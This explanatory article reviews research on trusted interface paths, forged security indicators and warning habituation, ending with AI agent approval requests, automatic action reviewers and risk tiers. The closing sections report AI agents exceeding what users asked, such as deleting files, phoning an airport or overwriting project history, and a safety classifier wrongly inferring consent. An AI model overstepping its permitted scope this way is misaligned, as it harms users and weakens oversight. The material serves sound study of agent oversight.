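Customised themes are the simplest version. If a user's browser is green with a picture of a cat, a fake window in the standard colours should stand out. Ye and Smith rejected the idea because people would have to know what a theme is and set one up, and most never change the default. They also pointed out that a forger could ask visitors whether they wanted the "classic or modern theme" and draw the fake window to match. Lawrence gave up on themes after seeing the printout in 2007, which had not alerted anyone even though the whole window was in a different style.

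In 2005, Rachna Dhamija and J. D. Tygar, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more elaborate two-part design called dynamic security skins.

- The browser has a special window for entering passwords, with a photograph assigned to the user or chosen by them in the background. The photograph stays on the user's computer, so a website cannot copy it.
- The browser and the site then run a login protocol in which the user proves knowledge of the password without sending it, and both sides calculate the same secret number. Each turns the number into an abstract pattern. The site puts its pattern on the page, the browser displays its own, and the user checks that they match.

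A forger who has never dealt with the user cannot calculate the pattern. Unlike the random borders, this design also helps the user check that the site is the right one. But it needs browsers and websites to change together, and a site gains nothing from changing until browsers support it. A forger can also leave out the special window and ask for the password in an ordinary web form, so the user has to notice that a step is missing, as with the Ctrl+Alt+Delete rule. Major browsers did not adopt this design either.

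Pet names require less of the website. The user gives a site a private name, such as "my bank", and the browser displays it whenever the user returns. On a forged site the name is missing, and the forger cannot draw it in a picture without knowing what the user chose. Of the remedies proposed at the time, Lawrence most liked a version by the engineer Tyler Close. As he describes it, the browser could combine a site's certificate with a secret value to produce a small icon, so that each user would see a different icon for the same site. A fraudulently obtained certificate would produce the wrong icon.

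Lawrence doesn't explain why browsers didn't adopt pet names. Pet names lost part of their purpose when certificate authorities began listing certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for fraudulent ones. An icon calculated from the certificate would change whenever the site renewed it, which would teach users to ignore changes. A name that the user has to type doesn't help on a first visit, when honest and fraudulent sites are both unnamed.

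Others tried to make the browser's own signals easier to pick out. Lawrence recalls that one certificate company built an extension that dimmed the whole screen except the genuine badge when the user pointed at it. Another team suggested scanning pages for anything that looked like a fake badge. Dimming helps only users suspicious enough to point at the badge. Scanning needs no effort from the user, but the software would have to recognise every picture that might deceive a person.

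### Is the line still worth defending?

Many people who work on browsers doubt that users know about the line between the browser's interface and the web page. In her 2019 conference talk *The URLephant in the Room*, Emily Stark of Google's Chrome team argued that web security relies on people noticing and understanding addresses, which works poorly because many rarely look at the address bar. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, a guide for the project's developers, reports that the project's own research found the line poorly understood. Where something appears on the screen matters less to people than whether it looks familiar and has cues such as a logo or their account name, and an AI-generated card can easily have both.

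Browser makers are still fixing flaws in this separation. When Google (2026) released Chrome 152 in August, it listed 327 security fixes, at least five of them for "UI misrepresentation", meaning that the browser's interface could show users something false. Google found all five itself and rated one of them High. GCVE's *User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information*, a list in a public vulnerability database, contains 512 records of this kind of flaw across all types of software. Its browser entries for 2026 run from a High-rated bug in Chrome for Android in January to another Android bug in October. These counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, so they can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

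Several of the bugs are in parts of the interface that browsers recently added or rearranged. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-14026 chromium-browser* (2026) records a spoofing flaw in Split View, which shows two pages side by side in one window. According to GCVE, in September Google fixed a flaw in Chrome's code for installing web apps that let an attacker imitate interface elements. The top strip has had flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11222* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Chrome's row of tabs that let a page fake its domain. In a 2024 Firefox bug, a page could place a text box over the address bar by combining full screen with a drop-down list.

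The Chromium project rated the Split View, web app and tab flaws Low severity, and it treats most full-screen bugs the same way. Its documents differ, however, on how serious full-screen bugs are. In its developer guide, Chromium warns that an attacker who covers the full-screen notice is very powerful, because no trustworthy pixels remain. In its full-screen FAQ, it says that hiding the notice is at most a low-severity issue and does no harm unless combined with other tactics. The project plans to improve the notice and show the browser's own interface at sensitive moments, rather than pursue each bug. It argues that malicious sites already abuse ordinary full screen and do not need the bugs.

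## Do people notice when a security indicator is forged or missing?

Solaris's trusted stripe, the dimmed screen behind a Windows permission prompt and the line of death in a browser help only users who notice when something on the screen is wrong. An attacker can draw a false security indicator or leave out a genuine one. Since 2006, researchers have tested both tactics on several thousand people, usually by staging harmless attacks.

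### A forged system window

In early 2012, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether a web page could collect computer passwords by imitating an operating system window (*Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*). They recruited 504 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $1 to review three online games. The first two games were real. The researchers secretly ran the third site, where participants saw a message that the game needed Microsoft's Silverlight (on Windows) or Apple's QuickTime (on a Mac). A copy of the system's password window then appeared inside the page.

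The researchers could not ethically collect the passwords or try them out, so they left the text encrypted in each participant's browser and received only its length. They then asked participants whether the password was real. Anyone who said no had to decide whether to let the researchers see the text, which gave people who had lied a good reason to admit it.

Of the 504 participants, 142 typed something into the password box, and 95 admitted it was their real password. Another nine denied it but would not let the researchers see the text, so the true number may be a little higher. The attack worked on about 27% of Windows users and 6% of Mac users. However, the researchers had put more work into the Windows imitations and warned against concluding that Mac users are more careful.

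The most successful imitation copied the User Account Control password prompt, and 57 of the 192 people assigned to it (30%) gave real passwords. It worked without the genuine prompt's dimmed background, which the researchers left out because a web page can dim only its own area. This result led them to doubt that dimming is an effective way to establish a trusted path.

Many of those who refused had not seen through the forgery. The researchers asked 356 people why they had not entered a password and let them tick several reasons. Of these, 209 (59%) feared that the software would harm their computer or steal information, and 180 (51%) did not know which password to enter. One participant who had refused wrote, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it". Nearly as many, 173 (49%), thought the window might be trying to steal their password. The researchers give this last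 figure as 35.3% in their introduction, but the counts in their results support 49%. Even 49% is probably too high, since the list of reasons may have suggested the idea to some people.

Most people who spotted the forgery knew how their own computer normally behaved. Some Windows users knew that their computer never asked for a password at this point. Mac users noticed that the window was off-centre or that the user name was missing. One Mac user displayed all open windows separately and saw that the password box was only part of the browser.

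The result depends on who took part and what they believed. Participants may have trusted the site because they knew Carnegie Mellon University had sent them there, even though the researchers had said they did not control the game sites. A few guessed that the window was part of a study. A real attacker could also correct the researchers' small mistakes, such as writing "Username" where Windows has "User name".

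For comparison, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite data from criminals' servers showing that about 8% of people who saw a fake virus scan started to download the fake antivirus program and about 5% installed it. That trick was different, but the data suggest that real attacks may succeed less often than those in the study. The researchers repeated their most successful kind of attack on 199 new participants that July, and 41 of them (21%) gave real passwords, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

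### A forged browser window

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested fake browser windows drawn inside a web page. Their 27 participants, mostly from the Seattle area, first logged in to the real sites of PayPal and Bank of the West. They then judged whether each of 12 sites was legitimate or fraudulent.

The researchers also tested a new indicator, the green address bar that Internet Explorer 7 showed for sites with the stricter Extended Validation certificates. One group read part of the browser's help file and saw green bars on the real sites. Another group saw the green bars without explanation, and a control group never saw them.

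The fake windows had an address bar, a padlock that opened a false certificate, and a false message from the browser's phishing filter. Participants could drag them, though not beyond the edge of the page. Across all groups, 63% judged the fake windows legitimate. The figure was the same whether or not the fake window matched the real one's colour, and most participants found the difference hard to see even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Lawrence seems to have been unusual in noticing a similar mismatch at once on a printout.

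Only three people rejected all the fake windows. Two tried features that the researchers had not built, such as the right-click menu, and the third refused to trust any pop-up window.

The green bar gave no significant protection. People who had read the help file were more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. The file also described the phishing filter, and several readers assumed that every fraudulent page would trigger a warning, so they took the absence of a warning as a good sign. Fake sites with addresses nearly identical to the real ones, such as www.bankofthevvest.com, fooled participants 48% of the time without a warning, but similar sites fooled them 11% of the time when the browser showed its yellow warning.

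With 27 people in three groups, chance could easily explain some of these differences, and the difference between the trained and control groups barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The researchers called their results an upper bound on how well the indicators work because they had told everyone to look for fakes, and people who are busy paying a bill are less likely to look.

Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), in *Why phishing still works*, used eye tracking to study whether better security indicators and wider knowledge of phishing had helped people spot phishing sites. Their participants knew they were looking for fraudulent sites but detected only 53% of them.

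### Missing signs at a real bank

Users can at least examine a forged indicator for mistakes, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a missing one. Several American banks nevertheless relied on customers to notice when a simple shared secret was missing. Customers chose a picture when they registered, and the site showed it on the login page before they typed a password. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised the picture, they would "know for sure" that they were on the real site.

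Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested these pictures on 67 customers of one bank in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). Dhamija had proposed dynamic security skins, a more elaborate version of the same idea, two years earlier. They recruited participants around Harvard University, paid them $25 and asked them to do five banking tasks on a laptop, such as finding out when they had last logged in. A program on the laptop altered the pages, but the real connection to the bank stayed encrypted throughout.

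1. During the third task, the researchers removed the signs of HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection. The address no longer began with "https", and the padlock was missing.
2. During the fourth, they also replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. The notice contained a spelling mistake.
3. During the fifth, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning from a test version of Internet Explorer 7, which advised people not to continue.

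Some participants played the role of a doctor with an invented account. A second group played the same role but were also told that the doctor cared about the safety of the password. The rest used their own accounts. The table shows how many in each group entered a password, out of those whose behaviour the researchers could confirm.

| What changed | Role play | Role play with a security hint | Own account |
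|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS signs removed | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture replaced by a notice | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

Nobody stopped when the padlock disappeared, perhaps partly because the bank had taught its customers to look at the picture instead. But 92% of people using their own money also carried on when the picture disappeared. One participant said that seeing the correct picture had persuaded him to ignore the browser's warning, so the picture may even have made people less likely to heed the warning, which was a better defence.

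The full-page warning stopped far more people, but the researchers always presented the changes in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people suspicious. The warning page was also new at the time, and people pay less attention to warnings they see often.

Critics have focused on the people who dropped out. The researchers excluded 21 people, including three who refused to sign the consent form because of privacy worries, five who could not remember their passwords or security answers, and one who stopped after the first task. Some of these nine may have been the most careful customers. Even if all nine had used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 34 people (68%) would still have entered their passwords. Most of the other 12 had never used the picture feature or did not know about it.

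The study also found that people using their own accounts behaved more cautiously than all the role players together (p = 0.037), which suggests that studies with invented accounts exaggerate how careless people are. The difference between the own-account group and the role players who received no security hint was not significant. The hint did not help, and the people who received it did slightly worse, perhaps by chance.

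### Larger, blinking and clickable pictures

Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, repeat the common criticisms that most participants in the Harvard study were students, that they sat in a university building, and that they may have felt obliged to finish the tasks. Herzberg and Margulies had also found a very different result when they followed computer science students who submitted coursework online. These students had to click on their chosen picture before logging in, and about 60% detected fake pages.

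Lee and Bauer attribute much of that success to the study's design. The students knew that attacks would come and could earn bonus points for spotting them. The researchers also removed the results of the 26% who did not cooperate during the first two semesters. The click might have helped too, and they set out to test this separately.

In April and May 2013, researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk to try out what looked like a new banking site. Over at least five days, participants logged in each time the site received a deposit for them, reported the amount and received the total as their pay. On every visit, a message told them not to enter a password if their picture and caption looked wrong. On the last visit, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture, and 352 of the 482 people who finished the study (73%) typed their password within the next five minutes.

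The researchers assigned people to 12 versions of the site or the study.

| Version | People | Entered password |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture and caption | 40 | 75% |
| Picture with nine times the area | 38 | 87% |
| Blinking picture | 42 | 57% |
| Click on the picture to continue | 39 | 74% |
| Copy a random word from the picture | 33 | 64% |
| Copy the caption | 43 | 70% |
| Picture uploaded by the user | 40 | 83% |
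| Uploaded, blinking and clickable | 39 | 74% |
| No caption | 41 | 78% |
| Two logins instead of five | 38 | 68% |
| Double pay | 45 | 78% |
| Told that bank sites were under attack | 44 | 68% |

Clicking on the picture made almost no difference, which supports the view that the students in the earlier study did better because they expected attacks. Uploading a picture did not help either, which is evidence against the idea that people would be more likely to notice a missing picture if it was their own.

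Only the blinking picture was significantly better than the ordinary one (p = 0.044). Lee and Bauer recommend that banks consider it, but the evidence is weak. They made 11 comparisons with the ordinary picture. If none of the changes had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. The version that combined blinking with an uploaded picture and a required click did no better than the ordinary one.

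Participants' accounts of what they did were unreliable. In the group with the ordinary picture, 92.5% said they had looked at it before entering the password, yet 75% logged in when it was missing. Some may have believed the maintenance notice, which is how a real attack would probably work.

The bank was fictitious, which probably made people less careful. One participant wrote that with a real account they would have left and tried again later. The researchers took few such comments as evidence that people had knowingly ignored the missing picture. They also had trouble obtaining a certificate, so the site lacked the usual HTTPS signs from the start. Paying people for logging in also gave them a reason to log in, and doubling the pay may have strengthened that reason as much as it did the incentive to be careful.

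### Company names in Chrome

Studies done in laboratories or with invented banks may not show how people behave at home. Until 2019, Chrome displayed a company's legal name beside the address when the site had an Extended Validation certificate. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), all Google employees, hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version for two weeks in January 2019 and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. The researchers looked for signs that people trusted the sites less without the name.

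| Behaviour on pages with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted a suggested payment card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the panel with site details | 0.25% | 0.02% |

The payment card percentage is the share of the browser's suggestions that users accepted. The other percentages are rates per visit to such a page. Only the last difference was statistically significant. People clicked on the company name more often than on a padlock alone, but rarely did anything in the panel that opened. They may have been curious, or the larger target may have attracted accidental clicks. Among the 20 most-visited sites with these certificates, the researchers found fewer visits to only one after correcting for the number of tests.

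The large numbers make this strong evidence that users didn't react to a missing company name on a site that was otherwise in order. But the experiment included no attack, only genuine sites with correct addresses, so a careful person who noticed the missing name and checked the address would have found nothing wrong and continued. The researchers acknowledge that a missing name might matter more if it prompted someone to inspect a false address.

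Researchers used surveys to test cases too risky to try on real users. In one, 592 Americans saw a PayPal login page and 650 Britons saw an HSBC one. Some versions showed the correct country code next to the company's name, and others showed the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. This imitated an attack in which someone registers a company with the same name in another country. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. No more than 8% of any American group, or 5% of any British one, mentioned it. One participant noticed the Mexican code on PayPal's page but thought it seemed "legit".

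In another survey, researchers showed 1,180 Americans screenshots of a Google sign-in page whose address began with accounts.google.com but belonged to tinyurl.com. Asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, including one that reduced it to the true domain, and none made people significantly less willing to log in. The participants had no password at stake, but the researchers thought that people would pay even less attention in normal use, when nobody asks how comfortable they feel.

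### Why Chrome removed the name and the padlock

Google acted on the results in August 2019, announcing that from version 77 Chrome would move the company name into the panel that opens when the user clicks the padlock (O'Brien, 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*). The main reason was that users did not seem to make safer choices, such as withholding a password, when the name was missing. The name also took up space and could be confusing, and Google wanted to stop presenting secure connections as something special. Apple had already removed the name from Safari in 2018.

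The company names shown to users could be confusing. Visitors to the personal finance site mint.com saw the name of its owner, Intuit, which they might not expect. Thompson and colleagues describe one researcher who obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another who registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company.

Chromium was more cautious about the evidence when it explained the change. It acknowledged that no single study proved the indicator completely ineffective or showed that nobody could make it work. It based the decision on the whole body of research and on Google's wish for a simpler interface.

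People did notice the padlock, but they misunderstood it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people for Google and found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. It shows only that the connection is encrypted, but Google explained that people often took it as a sign that the site itself was trustworthy. When the researchers asked people to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23% to 44% mentioned the padlock.

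Google announced the padlock's replacement in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The padlock had been useful when encrypted connections were rare, but by 2023 they were normal, and nearly all phishing sites used them too. A 2016 redesign had not corrected the mistaken belief that a padlock means a site is safe. According to Thurrott, a technology news site, Google also noted that the FBI and other organisations explicitly warn against this belief.

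In September 2023, Chrome 117 introduced the new icon, a pair of sliders like those on a settings menu. Google chose it because it does not suggest trustworthiness and looks more clickable, according to 9to5Google, another technology news site. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

Chrome therefore now draws attention to unencrypted pages instead of encrypted ones. Ye and Smith's forger exploited the blank space the browser left in its own display on unencrypted pages, and the change fills that space. It doesn't help against forgers who obtain an encrypted connection, as nearly all now do.

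### The certificate industry's objections

Companies that sold Extended Validation certificates had a financial interest in the results and objected as soon as the first ones appeared. In January 2007, Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for the certificate company VeriSign, argued on a mailing list that the study of fake browser windows had exposed a weakness in Internet Explorer 7's design, not in the certificates. Staikos (2007), a browser developer, replied that only a customisable interface could possibly get around the problem, unless users investigated each window.

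*It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* (Callan, 2019) made the fullest case for keeping the company name after Google and Mozilla decided to remove it. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells certificates.

- Almost no phishing sites have Extended Validation certificates, so the company name is useful information.
- Some users do understand the indicator, and browsers have taken it away from them.
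- Without it, people have to judge a site by its address, which is hard to read.
- If people don't understand the indicator, browser makers should improve it and teach people how to use it.

The first claim has some support. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, a report that Sectigo hosts, cite earlier work that did not find domains with these certificates associated with phishing. In Sectigo's 2019 podcast *Why Do Browsers and Academic Research Say Different Things About EV SSL?*, Callan and a co-host accused browser makers of acting against such findings. But studies of certificates don't test how users behave. A clean record means that a site showing a company name is probably honest, but the name protects people from forgeries only if they also stop when it is missing.

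People have good reason not to treat a missing company name as a warning. In Google's data, only about 6% of page visits were to sites with certificates that display the name. Nearly all the other visits were presumably harmless, so a person who treated the name's absence as a danger sign would hardly be able to use the web. At most, a user could learn to expect the name on a few particular sites, such as their bank's. Criminals rarely abused these certificates, perhaps in part because they could fool people without a company name.

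Google's experiment doesn't rule out that a small minority benefited from the name. Its results are compatible with form submissions falling by up to 0.3 percentage points from 43% when the name disappeared, a loss of fewer than one in a hundred submissions. Callan's informed users could be among the people who stopped, or they could have checked the address and correctly carried on.

The third claim is correct but limited. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked 94 Americans to name the site behind each of a series of addresses, with no web page to distract them. Participants identified 93% of ordinary addresses but only 40% of misleading ones, such as one that began with a familiar company's name and ended in an unrelated domain. Yet 96% believed that their own methods protected them well enough. Browser makers thus removed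 a sign that people ignored and left them with another that they often misread. This is a reason to want a better indicator, but it does not show that the company name protected people.

Few researchers have tested better designs against an attack. Thompson and colleagues review a study in which about half of 28 participants noticed a redesigned display of the company name, but only a few seemed to use it when making decisions. In another study, a new design made 40 participants more confident and better informed, but the researchers did not test whether it helped people detect such attacks. In their own surveys, Thompson and colleagues tried 14 variations in how names and addresses are displayed, and none significantly changed people's judgments. Callan calls for innovation and user education but does not describe a design.

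The study by Jackson and colleagues can fairly be called small and old, since it tested 27 people on a browser from 2006. That criticism is much weaker for the newer work, a field experiment with millions of users and surveys of more than 2,000 people in 2018 and 2019. A better criticism is that Google ran the newer work, chose what to measure and wanted a simpler browser. The security researcher Scott Helme had a similar complaint about the other side. Certificate companies had advertised great benefits for years, but he had yet to read any compelling research that supported them.

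### What the experiments cannot show

The setting of a study can make participants more or less careful than usual. A university's name may make them feel safe, and payment gives them a reason to finish the task. Participants who know they are being watched, or who have guessed that the study is about security, may be more careful. Studies in which participants knew they were looking for fakes probably overestimate how often people detect them in ordinary life, while studies with invented accounts probably underestimate it, as the Harvard comparison suggests.

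Researchers could avoid most of these effects by attacking people without telling them, but this can upset participants. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent students phishing emails without asking for consent. Many students felt angry and violated afterwards. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. The influence of a familiar sender is worrying for approval cards that arrive from a user's own assistant.

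Small groups also hide real differences. Lee and Bauer had about 40 people in each group, so a change in the picture had to alter the login rate by roughly 16 percentage points to count as statistically significant. A design that protected one customer in ten would have appeared not to work, even though an effect of that size would be useful to banks and browsers because they have so many users.

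Nearly all of these experiments tested whether people would type a password or feel comfortable logging in. A user approving a request has to check what is about to happen as well as who is asking. The closest test was the survey with the wrong country codes, which put one false detail inside an indicator that otherwise looked right, and very few people mentioned it. A wrong account number on a payment card would matter more to the person paying, so it is unclear how far that result applies to approvals.

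A short study cannot show what people would do after years with a better system. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that such habits form slowly, so to prove that a new trusted path works, researchers would have to give it to people who rely on it every day. They suggest combining two older defences, so that the user first presses a reserved key and then expects to see a secret picture. If the picture was missing, the user could press the key again to check. They did not test the idea, and they expected it to fail if ordinary programs kept asking for the same password in windows that anyone could imitate.

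## Why do people stop reading warnings and approval requests?

People can also ignore a security message that they have seen. The usual cause is habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. Unlike the bank customers who overlooked their missing picture, a habituated user knows the dialog is there, because work can't continue until it closes. But they have learned from dozens of earlier dialogs that clicking yes does no harm.

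A user who quickly clicks through a warning may be habituated, but may also be tired or have correctly judged the warning a false alarm. People who build AI agents use the term "approval fatigue" for both tiredness and habituation.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013 many security specialists believed warnings were useless. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief on 25.4 million real Chrome and Firefox warnings, shown to people who had agreed to share usage statistics. Each warning replaced the page, and users could leave or click through to the site. A certificate warning meant the browser could not verify the site's identity.

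| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site with malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Users of both browsers clicked through certificate warnings far less often than the rate of more than 90% that some writers on agents still repeat.

Chrome's certificate warning stopped a much smaller share of people than the others did. Extra clicks don't seem to deter people much, although Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass and Chrome's took one. About 85% of those who reached Firefox's final dialog went ahead, and Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks to bypass, stopped fewer people than Firefox's, which took one. A bigger difference may be that Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again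 on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its results exclude warnings that people would probably have heeded.

The best evidence of habituation in this data comes from comparing types of certificate error. The most common error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those warnings. People also decided faster on the most common error. They clicked through about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. However, Akhawe and Felt did not follow individuals over time, so they could not show that the same person paid less attention with each warning.

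The more successful warnings had three things in common.

- They interrupted people. In an earlier laboratory study of 60 people, simulated phishing caught 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its blocking one and nobody who saw Firefox's blocking one.
- They recommended a choice. When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that visual cues steered people towards leaving, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.
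- They were rare and usually right. Almost every malware and phishing warning was about a site that really was dangerous, whereas certificate warnings often came from a badly configured but honest site.

Even the certificate warnings were rare compared with AI agents' approval requests. Chrome installations that showed any averaged fewer than four in about five weeks.

### How often agents ask, and how often people agree

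Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. According to the review, asking a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval requests, one for each file change, command or call to another service.

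Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Otherwise, these users would have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the requests, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% if only one in a thousand were harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, which suggests that they read some things. But plans also give users more reasons to say no than permission requests do, since they may dislike an approach even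 if it is safe.

To measure attention directly, researchers have to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

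Ordinary users may be less careless than these testers, who worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. In those studies, 55% to 80% of people clicked through Firefox warnings, while 33% clicked through a very similar warning at home. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in a session. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that it tested on the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation.

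Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review requests more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were more careful about four sensitive types of action. A diff may help because it gives people something definite to check.

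Even before they have had time to become habituated, people approve requests they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action spent less than two and a half minutes on the task and allowed 40% of the seven. Most (88%) let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which looks helpful, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

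### Risk tiers and automatic review

Agent makers have responded by sorting actions by risk and asking users to approve fewer of them. In its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, as do actions that the user's own settings allow.
2. Changes to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can review and undo them later.
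3. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. Anthropic launched this "auto mode" in March 2026 and in August made it the default on most plans for individuals and small teams.

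OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The other 720 would once have interrupted the user. A second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the first agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. The code editor Cursor has also added an automatic review mode, according to *Deep dive on sandbox*, a post on its forum.

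### What happens to rare harmful requests

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day that might need approval, 250 working days a year, and one in a thousand is harmful. That is 25 harmful actions a year out of 25,000. Suppose also that the user recognises and rejects every harmful request they inspect, and approves the requests they don't inspect. If they inspect a share *s* of the requests, an average of 25 × (1 − *s*) harmful actions run each year, which is 22.5 at 10% and 12.5 at 50%.

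Few people would keep up even the 50%. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, the user spends more than eight hours reading for each harmful request found. Someone who stops reading after a few weeks of harmless requests is responding sensibly to experience.

If the system shows the user fewer requests and lets the other actions run, the user catches *r* × *s′* of the harmful actions, where *r* is the share of harmful actions that the system still shows and *s′* is the share of those requests that the user now inspects. The change is an improvement only if *r* × *s′* is greater than the old *s*.

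| What the user sees | Requests a year | Harmful ones among them | Share inspected | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 25,000 | 25 | 10% | 22.5 |
| A random tenth | 2,500 | 2.5 | 90% | 22.75 |
| The riskiest tenth, including every harmful action | 2,500 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| The riskiest tenth, including every harmful action | 2,500 | 25 | 90% | 2.5 |

Choosing which approval requests to cut matters more than how many are cut. Cutting them at random doesn't help, even if the user becomes nine times as attentive, because most of the harmful actions then run without anyone seeing them. Cutting requests for harmless actions helps a great deal, but only if the user's attention improves.

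An automatic reviewer can replace the user altogether. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, and at that rate 2.75 of the 25 harmful actions would run. On real company traffic, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 100 a year here. If the system referred every blocked action to the user, there would be about 122 requests a year, or one every two working days, and nearly one in five would be harmful. A user who inspected 90% of the requests would approve about two harmful actions without inspecting them, bringing the total that run to about five. The total rises because the user can only overturn blocks. To catch what the reviewer misses, the user has to see some of the actions it would allow.

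The 89% probably overstates how well the reviewer performs, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous. When Anthropic tested the earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. Assuming that users recognise every harmful request they inspect also overstates how well they perform, because the text of a request may not show what the action will do.

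### Should a person still decide?

Part of the case for drastically cutting approval requests is that annoyed users bypass them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some turn off all restrictions, or write rules that allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If the realistic alternative to an automatic reviewer is no check at all, even an imperfect reviewer is a big improvement.

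Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison is only suggestive, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in these decisions, even though they call current approval systems broken. Their best argument is that a reviewer can't know what the user has not said. Anthropic's account of its classifier's mistakes supports this. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

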